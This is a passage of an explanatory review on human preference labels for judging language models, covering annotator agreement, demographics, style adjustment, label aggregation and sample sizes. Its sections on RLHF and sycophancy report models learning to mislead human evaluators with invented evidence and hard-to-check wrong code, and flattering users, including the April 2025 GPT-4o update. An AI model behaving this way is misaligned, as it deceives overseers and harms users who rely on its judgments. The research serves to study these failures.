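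Jha suggests another explanation: the judges may have learned crowdworkers' tastes, because developers often train open models on crowdworkers' preferences. Nobody has tested this, because the developers have not published where the training labels came from. The two studies also used different judges, and neither tried its judges on the other's data.

An earlier paper, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 language models against human labels from 20 datasets. On graded scales, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that both non-experts and language models may rely on surface features, but call this speculative. The comparison does not settle whether the result depends on who is asked, because the experts and non-experts mostly labelled different datasets, and the experts may have had harder tasks.

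### Age, politics and country

People with similar expertise can still want different things from a chatbot. In the largest test so far, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*), researchers at the study-recruitment company Prolific, had 23,404 people in the US and UK chat with two unnamed models at once and choose the better one or a tie. The study covered 28 models and grouped participants by age, ethnicity and politics.

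Age made the most difference to a model's rank. Its rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, came first among older people in both countries.

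A model can move a few places in the ranking because of a small difference in win rate, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Chance will also have moved some models in each group's ranking. But chance affects the rankings by ethnicity and politics too, so the larger shift by age is probably real.

It is less clear whether older and younger people would disagree about the same responses. Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics, so a model could do badly with older people because it is weak on the subjects they ask about. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and that models' ranks changed with the type of conversation. Researchers would need to show people of different ages the same pairs of responses to separate differences in preference from differences in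 topic.

PRISM also suggests that preferences differ between regions. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the overall ranking of 21 models, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the US. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation to reduce the effect of topic, but these shifts could still be partly noise, because the rankings varied considerably even between random samples of 100 people.

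They also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everyone. In the US, a model chosen by 100 white participants tended to suit the population slightly better than one chosen by 100 representative participants, but it suited non-white people less well. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside up to three others.

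## Can annotators agree and still be wrong?

Comparing panels of annotators can expose a bias that only some of them have, but not one that nearly everyone shares. If all annotators find confident writing more believable, their labels can be reliable without being valid. Kappa and alpha won't reveal this problem because they only measure how much annotators agree with each other.

Suppose the more confident of two responses is also the more accurate in 70 of 100 pairs, and the less accurate in the other 30. Suppose also that each annotator independently picks the confident response 90% of the time. Two annotators will then agree on 82% of pairs, which gives a respectable kappa of 0.64 if the responses are shown in random order. But each annotator picks the more accurate response only 66% of the time, and a majority of eleven does so only 70% of the time, because adding annotators mostly makes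 the panel choose the confident response more consistently.

Real annotators also seem to share mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which counted every tie as "inaccurate", but people probably also tended to miss the same errors.

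A model's win rate can rise because the model has become more honest or because it has become more convincing, and developers who read preference labels as evidence of alignment can't tell which from the labels alone. To find out, researchers need to separately check whether the responses are true, or run an experiment that changes the style and keeps the content the same.

### Confidence and missed errors

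In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people miss mistakes. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored each response's quality and another marked its errors. The researchers marked errors themselves in a sample of 300 examples per error type.

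The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers thought the cautious responses had more errors than the ordinary ones.

Measuring agreement was little help in spotting this problem. In a related experiment with the same kinds of task, crowdworkers' agreement on errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, levels the researchers considered good. The weak point is the researchers' own labels, because the researchers had predicted the effect and acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased.

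People may also give factual errors little weight when they judge overall quality. In the related experiment of 900 responses, a refusal lowered the quality score far more than a factual error did. But crowdworkers labeled the errors, and an error that people overlook can't lower their scores, so the result doesn't show that they gave little weight to the errors they noticed.

### Training a model to win approval

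Shared mistakes become more serious when a developer trains a model on human approval, because the model may learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers, then asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training.

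In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Correctness barely improved in either task, but evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

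| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the models were trained. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

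In the programming study, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If two evaluators' verdicts had only correctness in common, they would have correlated at 0.49², or about 0.24. Much of the rest probably came from similar methods of checking. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it worked.

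The study has important limits. Each reading passage was about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) long, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programming reward was only an imitation of human approval. But annotators often have little time in practice, and models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

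*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top satisfaction rating. In a marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and unverified claims, and more often misled people with true statements (paltering).

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people preferred sycophantic responses in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses on 23 features, then used the features to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more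 likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then wrote prompts that stated 266 misconceptions and had five crowdworkers compare a persuasive response that agreed with each one against a response that corrected it. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the persuasive response, some of those choices may reflect ignorance more than a preference for flattery.

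*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a larger analysis from 2026, found that the preference for agreement varies considerably between datasets. It covers Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

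| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The paper concludes that the preference is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That fits Anthropic's data, but on Arena the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The figures for individual claim types may be imprecise, because some could rest on little more than 100 comparisons. Even so, the results make it unlikely that people always reward agreement.

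Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also found that people had little preference for flattery. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, while LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. But the flattery was sometimes clumsy, with phrases such as "your insightful question", and people may be more receptive to a response that subtly takes their side.

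Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested that subtler kind of agreement in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read an AI's response to a dispute in which online readers had judged the user to be wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, the AI either affirmed the user's behaviour or did not.

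In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also became more convinced that they (or the user in the story) were in the right, and less willing to apologise or make amends, with willingness 10% lower in the live experiment. Quality ratings can therefore rise as the advice gets worse, though the researchers couldn't know who was at fault in the live conversations.

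### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

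The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The usual checks did not stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Such tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. It followed the users' feedback despite the testers'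 doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try an optional early-access phase, and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

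OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the thumbs ratings contributed. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured the same preference for agreement more precisely.

### How leaderboards adjust for style

Annotators also tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted responses. Individuals differ over how much detail they want, but if voters lean towards length overall, models that write long answers will rank higher. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena's operators began to adjust for this. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise predicts each vote only from the two models' strengths, *a* and *b*:

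chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a* − *γz*))

Here *z* measures how much longer the first response is, and *γ* measures how strongly voters favour length. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length and standardises the result, so 20 extra tokens count for more between short responses than between long ones. The regression estimates *γ* and the models' strengths together, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks models by strength alone. Headers, bold text and lists each get a similar term.

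Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. Between two equally strong models, a response that is one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time. The same increase in headers, bold text or lists would raise the win rate by less than one percentage point. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the analysis and found that very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

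Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. They measured length, formatting, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. With all these features included, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 16.8% for vocabulary variety and 8.3% for length. An 11% increase in odds raises an even chance of winning to only 52.6%. But many models' scores are so close that the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

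The adjustment did not make the ranking a better guide to ability. The researchers compared the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the 38 models on both lists, the correlation was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with the six other benchmarks they used, though none of the differences was conclusive.

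### When style is part of a good answer

One reason may be that the adjustment removes something people rightly value. A complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. If voters choose a longer response because it covers more, the regression still attributes the win to length and lowers the scores of models that usually give fuller answers. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better.

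The Compar:IA votes fit this explanation to some extent. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones, as we would expect if extra detail is useful up to a point. Similarly, very negative responses on Arena beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to "roast" them. Arena's operators note that such responses gave people what they wanted.

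Experiments that change only the style give better evidence than votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested padding, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). Lists seem to be an exception, because the reward models' choices of them mostly matched the human majority. So people may like length mainly for the content it brings, and a model trained on their choices may learn to reward length itself.

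Style can also account for most of what is predictable in a set of labels. *Style over Substance* (2026) audits 1,625 human comparisons of written descriptions of emotions and finds almost no signal left after removing style. But its measure of style includes which model wrote each description, and some models may write better descriptions, so the measure may also capture quality.

The same distinction applies to confidence. A user who wants a direct answer has good reason to prefer a correct answer stated confidently. But Hosking and colleagues found that confidence also made people overlook errors. A style adjustment can't correct that, because it reduces a model's average advantage from style without identifying the votes in which someone believed a false claim.

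Whether to adjust the ranking for style therefore depends on what it is for. Someone choosing a chatbot may want the raw ranking, because they will have to read the chatbot's answers with their formatting. If the votes are being used to judge accuracy, a separate accuracy test is needed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which at least shows how much a model's position depends on style.

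### Can annotators get better at spotting errors?

Asking annotators about accuracy separately from style isn't enough to make their accuracy judgments reliable. The crowdworkers who missed errors in confident responses had been asked directly about factual errors. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed people responses that belonged to a different prompt. People marked these as less factual as well as less relevant, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the prompt. A bad overall impression of the responses seems to have affected how people judged their facts.

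*SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, combined detailed criteria with a written justification for every choice. The winning response was longer in only 51.05% of comparisons. But the responses were short, and winners were only 14 tokens longer on average, so length had little chance to affect the choices. There was also no comparison group without the criteria and justifications, so the result doesn't show that they reduced a preference for longer responses.

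More knowledgeable or careful raters may catch more errors, at least when they can check the answer. On *Search Arena* (2025), where models cite web pages, users favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Voters on *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people also penalised research answers whose citations did not match the reference list. But experienced Python programmers still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

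Fact-checking aids have the best experimental support. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right on 87.7% of the Gemini sentences. They accepted its verdict when it was confident and gave the other 280 sentences to people. People were right on 71.3% of those, compared with 60.5% for the AI, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found.

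Showing people the AI's verdict and confidence worked less well because they relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. As raters gained practice, even the search results stopped helping, and the aids that pushed them towards an answer began to make them less accurate. The study covered only single sentences, so it is unclear how much such aids would improve preference labels for whole responses, where annotators have many claims to check and may still care more about qualities other than accuracy.

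## How should conflicting labels be combined, and how many are needed?

Extra labels can reduce random error, but they can't correct a bias that all the annotators share. Majority vote is the usual way to combine several people's labels for a pair of responses. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace the custom of collecting three to five labels per item to research on training models, and doubt that so few are enough for evaluating models.

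Majority vote hides how close each vote was and gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. It can also change a win rate. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer model A's response. Individual labels give A a win rate of about 60%, however many people label each prompt. Majority labels give A an expected win rate of 65% with three annotators per prompt, 75% with eleven, and close to 100% with a very large panel. Win rates based on majority labels are therefore hard to compare between studies with different panel sizes.

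### Estimating each annotator's errors

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and which label is probably right for each item. It describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person records each label when the true label is A, B or a tie. For example, someone who avoids taking sides often records a tie when the true label is A.

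If the confusion matrices were known, the probability of each true label would follow from Bayes' rule:

probability that the true label is *t* ∝ (share of items whose true label is *t*) × (product, over annotators, of the chance that each would record the label they did if *t* were true)

The true labels and the annotators' error rates are both unknown, so the method alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. It usually starts with the majority labels and calculates how often each annotator disagrees with them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probable label of every item, uses the new labels to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation, or EM.

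Suppose Ana picks the right response 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara, the weak annotator, 60%. They make mistakes independently, there are no ties, and response A is the right choice as often as response B. The table shows the method's results when its estimates of their error rates are good.

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Majority label | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 98% |
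| A | A | B | A | 96% |
| A | B | A | A | 77% |
| A | B | B | B | 60% |

In the last row, Ben and Cara outvote Ana, but the method still gives Ana's choice, A, the higher score. A scores 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072 and B scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048, so A has 60% of the total. Majority vote is right 87.6% of the time in this example, which is worse than using Ana's labels alone (90%).

The method can find these error rates without an answer key because they affect how often people agree. Ana and Ben will agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cara on 58%, and Ben and Cara on 56%. If all three do better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% fit those figures. The first round puts Cara's accuracy too high, at 70%, because her own vote helps decide the majority, but later rounds correct this.

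*To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) compared majority vote with expectation-maximization (EM) on images with artificially added labelling errors. EM often left fewer wrong labels but took much longer to run.

The method relies on annotators making their mistakes independently. If Ben and Cara both favour confident responses while Ana checks the facts, Ben and Cara will agree with each other more than with Ana. The method will then rate Ana as the least reliable.

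### Do error models make rankings more stable?

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model to rank AI systems. Its Dawid–Skene baseline keeps only the most probable label for each item. STABLEVAL keeps all the probabilities and converts them into credit, typically 1 for a correct response, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an incorrect one. A response with a 60% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being partly correct gets 0.75, and a system's score is its average credit. Removing one annotator can flip a majority label but usually changes the credit only slightly.

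The researchers tested this by recalculating the rankings from random subsets of annotators. The last three columns of the table show how much a system's rank typically varied, measured as the average standard deviation in rank positions.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6 | 65 | 6,710 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
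| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 2 | 8 | 9,571 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | 2,859 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | 78 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

The gain on MT-Bench is small, from about a quarter of a place in the ranking to a fifth of a place. With all the annotators included, STABLEVAL and majority vote ranked the six models in the same order. ConvAbuse and QAGS are weak tests because each has only two systems. On MSLR, which has very few labels, STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote.

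The MT-Bench result also depends on a questionable conversion. Annotators compared two responses, but STABLEVAL requires a label for each, so the researchers treated a win as correct, a tie as partly correct and a loss as incorrect. The published counts suggest that each vote produced two labels, and that a response's seven or so labels came from comparisons with different opponents. A mediocre response that beat a weak opponent and lost to a strong one would then look like a response that people disagreed about. This may be why agreement was only 53%, compared with 63% to 67% when two people judged the same MT-Bench pair. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers gave ties a different value, but that check does not address this problem.

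Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations with known true scores. When 40% of annotators were adversarial, the mean squared error was 0.0084 for majority vote, 0.0055 for STABLEVAL and 0.0035 for Dawid–Skene. With only three labels per item, though, STABLEVAL had a larger error than majority vote (0.0057 against 0.0048), so a stable ranking can still be inaccurate.

### When there is no right answer

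Error models suit questions with a right answer, such as whether a program works or whether an article supports a summary. They are a poor fit for matters of taste because they treat unusual preferences as mistakes and give less weight to labels from people who hold them.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) also assumes that each pair has a "latent true preference", although it describes this as a statistical summary and not as an objectively correct answer. It uses Dawid–Skene estimates to give a pair less weight during training when reliable annotators disagreed about it.

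The alternative is to keep the full distribution of labels, for example by recording that 60% of annotators chose A and 40% chose B. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) measures LLM judges against the observed distribution of human labels instead of an inferred true label. A distribution is better for predicting how a new reader will react, and the distributional reward models described earlier learn from such data. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) found that models trained on all the individual labels gave better-calibrated probabilities than models trained on majority labels, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. Training on majority labels was more robust when the model described the data poorly.

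A distribution of labels preserves annotators' mistakes as well as minority tastes, so it helps to ask about accuracy and preference separately, then combine the accuracy labels with an error model and report the preference labels as a distribution. Later researchers can choose either method if the dataset includes every individual label.

### More pairs or more labels per pair?

An evaluator who can afford 300 labels could collect one label on each of 300 pairs or three labels on each of 100. For estimating a win rate, the 300 pairs are better. To see why, record each label as 1 if the annotator chose model A and 0 if not, and let *p* be the share of people who would choose A for a particular pair. Labels vary because *p* differs between pairs and because people judging the same pair differ:

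variance of one label = variance of *p* between pairs + average of *p*(1 − *p*) within pairs

If A's overall win rate is 60%, the variance of one label is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. We can use the agreement rate to split this into variance within pairs and variance between pairs. If *p* is the probability that an annotator prefers A on a given pair, the variance within that pair is *p*(1 − *p*), and two annotators disagree with twice that probability, 2*p*(1 − *p*). If annotators agree 65% of the time, the average variance within pairs is 0.35 / 2 = 0.175, which leaves 0.065 between pairs. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from differences between people judging the same pair.

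This may seem to favour asking more people about each pair. But a label on a new pair averages out both kinds of variation, while another label on the same pair averages out only the differences between annotators. With *N* pairs and *K* labels per pair:

variance of the win rate = 0.065 / *N* + 0.175 / (*N* × *K*)

For 300 labels, this gives:

| Labels per pair | Pairs | Margin of error for the win rate | Equivalent number of single-label pairs |
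|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | ±5.5 points | 300 |
| 3 | 100 | ±6.9 points | 195 |
| 5 | 60 | ±8.0 points | 144 |
| 10 | 30 | ±10.3 points | 87 |

Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proved a related result for classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. With a large enough budget, an evaluator is most likely to identify the better of two classifiers by collecting one label per item. The main exceptions are when labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier and when new items are expensive. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in practice, with rankings consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two ratings each.

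Each new pair costs money because someone has to find the prompt and generate the responses. If a new pair costs *c* times as much as a label, the best number of labels per pair in this example is roughly √(*c* × 0.175 / 0.065). Three labels per pair become worthwhile when a new pair costs about three times as much as a label, as it might with long documents or expensive agent tasks.

The formula also assumes that each label comes from a different person. If a few people do all the labelling, their personal leanings don't average out. Suppose model A's win rate varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 10 points. This alone adds a standard error of about 4.5 points with five annotators and 1.4 points with 50, however many pairs they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how each rater behaves across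 items increased the number of labels needed for a significant result. On one measure for a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

An evaluator still needs repeated labels on some pairs to measure agreement and to separate the variance between prompts from the variance within them. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports a variance between prompts of 0.102 on Chatbot Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, and concludes that curated prompts give more consistent results. But the reported variance within Arena prompts is 0.000, almost certainly because hardly any prompt there gets more than one vote. All the disagreement between people then counts as a difference between prompts, so the two between-prompt figures aren't comparable.

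### When one pair needs several labels

One label gives very little information about how opinion divides on a particular pair. If 60% of people would choose A, an estimate of that share from three labels has a standard error of 28 percentage points. The error falls to 15 points with ten labels and to 5 with about 100. Evaluators therefore need several labels per pair to find contested pairs or to test whether an LLM judge can predict how people will split.

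Pandita and colleagues simulated evaluations based on five datasets of toxicity, safety, offensiveness and job-related labels. For every dataset, at least one measure could reliably separate two models with 1,000 labels or fewer, but this almost always took more than ten labels per item. Measures that use the full distribution benefited most from extra labels. Some of the benefit may have come from extra model responses, because whenever the simulation added human labels, it also added responses per item from each model.

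Training can be different because a model can learn from similar prompts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained LLM judges to predict the share of people who would prefer each response. Judges trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each predicted these shares better than judges trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. However, the two groups were also trained with different methods, and the labels came from a language model playing various personas, not from people.

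### How many comparisons are enough?

The number of comparisons depends mostly on how close the two models are. Evaluators usually test at the two-sided 5% level, which means that if the models are equally good, there is a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one better. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and 80% is a common minimum. If *d* is the distance between the win rate and 50%, the standard approximation that Lee gives is:

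comparisons needed ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4*d*²) = 1.96 / *d*²

The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces the 0.84.

| Win rate without mistakes | Labels flipped at random | Observed win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 544 | 730 |
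| 55% | None | 55% | 784 | 1,051 |
| 52% | None | 52% | 4,900 | 6,567 |

Random mistakes make a difference harder to detect because they pull the win rate towards 50%. If annotators choose the wrong response 20% of the time, a 60% win rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. The margin above 50% falls from 10 points to 6, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 196 to 544. A win rate from a pilot study already includes such mistakes, so it needs no further correction for them.

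These figures assume one label per pair and leave out ties. If 20% of comparisons end in a tie, an evaluator needs to collect 245 to get 196 with a winner. With three labels per pair and the 65% agreement rate from the earlier example, the evaluator needs about 302 labels on 101 pairs, instead of 196 labels on 196 pairs.

Closely matched models need far more comparisons to tell apart. Arena's leader in September 2026 had an expected win rate of about 52% against the tenth-ranked model, so detecting the difference reliably would take nearly 5,000 direct comparisons. Its expected win rate against the second-ranked model was 50.3%, so separating those two would take more than 200,000.

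### Are published evaluations large enough?

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) surveyed human evaluations at a major language-technology conference in 2019. Among 117 comparisons from 41 papers, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200. The most common design, with three people rating each of 100 items, was too small to reliably detect an improvement in average rating of less than 20 points on a 100-point scale. This estimate assumes the amount of variation typical of the datasets examined.

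They recommend more workers per item, which seems to conflict with collecting one label per pair. But they were mainly asking how to improve evaluations that had too few ratings overall, not how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items. More workers also help average out differences in how generously people rate.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 100 comparisons, a win rate has to reach about 60% to be significant. If the true rate is 55%, any significant result in the right direction will show at least double the real lead.

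*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of evaluation practice, cites a survey in which the median human evaluation covered 100 generated texts. Only 23% of the surveyed papers reported a statistical analysis.

Lee provides newer evidence from 34 pairs of models, each with at least 200 decisive Arena votes. Most pairs were easy to separate, and the median pair needed only 26 votes for 90% power. But six pairs (17.6%) had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and a typical pair in that group needed about 506 votes. The sample is small and includes older models, so it is weak evidence of how often today's leading models are this close.

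It is safer to decide in advance how small a difference would matter, and plan the number of comparisons around that, than to rely on a pilot's result. Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate how many more are needed. In one example, a 56% win rate in 50 comparisons implies a full study of 731. But the pilot's margin of error is about 14 points, so the models could be equal, or the true win rate could be 70%, in which case about 66 comparisons would be enough.

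### Stopping early

Evaluators can also save labels by stopping once the winner is clear. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every few labels makes a false result more likely. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that allows repeated checks.

The test keeps a score for each model, starting at 1. If the evaluator expects the better model to win 60% of comparisons, a model's score is multiplied by 1.2 each time it wins and by 0.8 each time it loses. The evaluator stops when either score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of choosing the worse model to 5% or less. If the better model's true win rate is 60%, this takes about 150 comparisons on average, though some runs take much longer.

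Their full method also chooses which models to compare and which prompts to use, and corrects for choosing some prompts more often than others. It produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the total evaluation budget. Lee, by contrast, proves that choosing prompts cleverly can't help much when all types of prompt are about equally informative. The two results are compatible, because an evaluator can still save labels by stopping early when one model is clearly better and by skipping comparisons that the ranking doesn't need. Close models would still require many comparisons, about 3,700 on average for the betting test at a 52% win rate.

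## Do BLEU and ROUGE track human preference?

Telling two closely matched models apart can take thousands of human comparisons, so an automatic score that tracked human preference would be useful. BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a response's wording with a reference answer, match people's choices fairly often when a strong model wrote the reference. They do much worse when the reference is just one of many good answers to the prompt.

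### How the scores work

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the metric as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it calculates precision, the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation.

Plain precision is easy to exploit. The response "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips the count of each word or phrase to the maximum number of times it occurs in any single reference. This reference contains "the" twice, so the score drops to 2 out of 7.

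The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, *BP*:

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Without the brevity penalty, the two-word response "of the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contained the phrase. If the response has *c* words and the reference closest to it in length has *r*, the penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is less than *r*, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A response half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. Overlong responses need no separate penalty, because unmatched words already lower the precision.

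BLEU runs from 0 to 1, although many researchers multiply it by 100. Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a response with no matching four-word sequence scores 0, even if it shares many single words with the reference. Programs that score single responses usually avoid this by smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced several metrics for comparing automatic summaries with summaries written by people. ROUGE-N divides by the length of the reference instead of the response:

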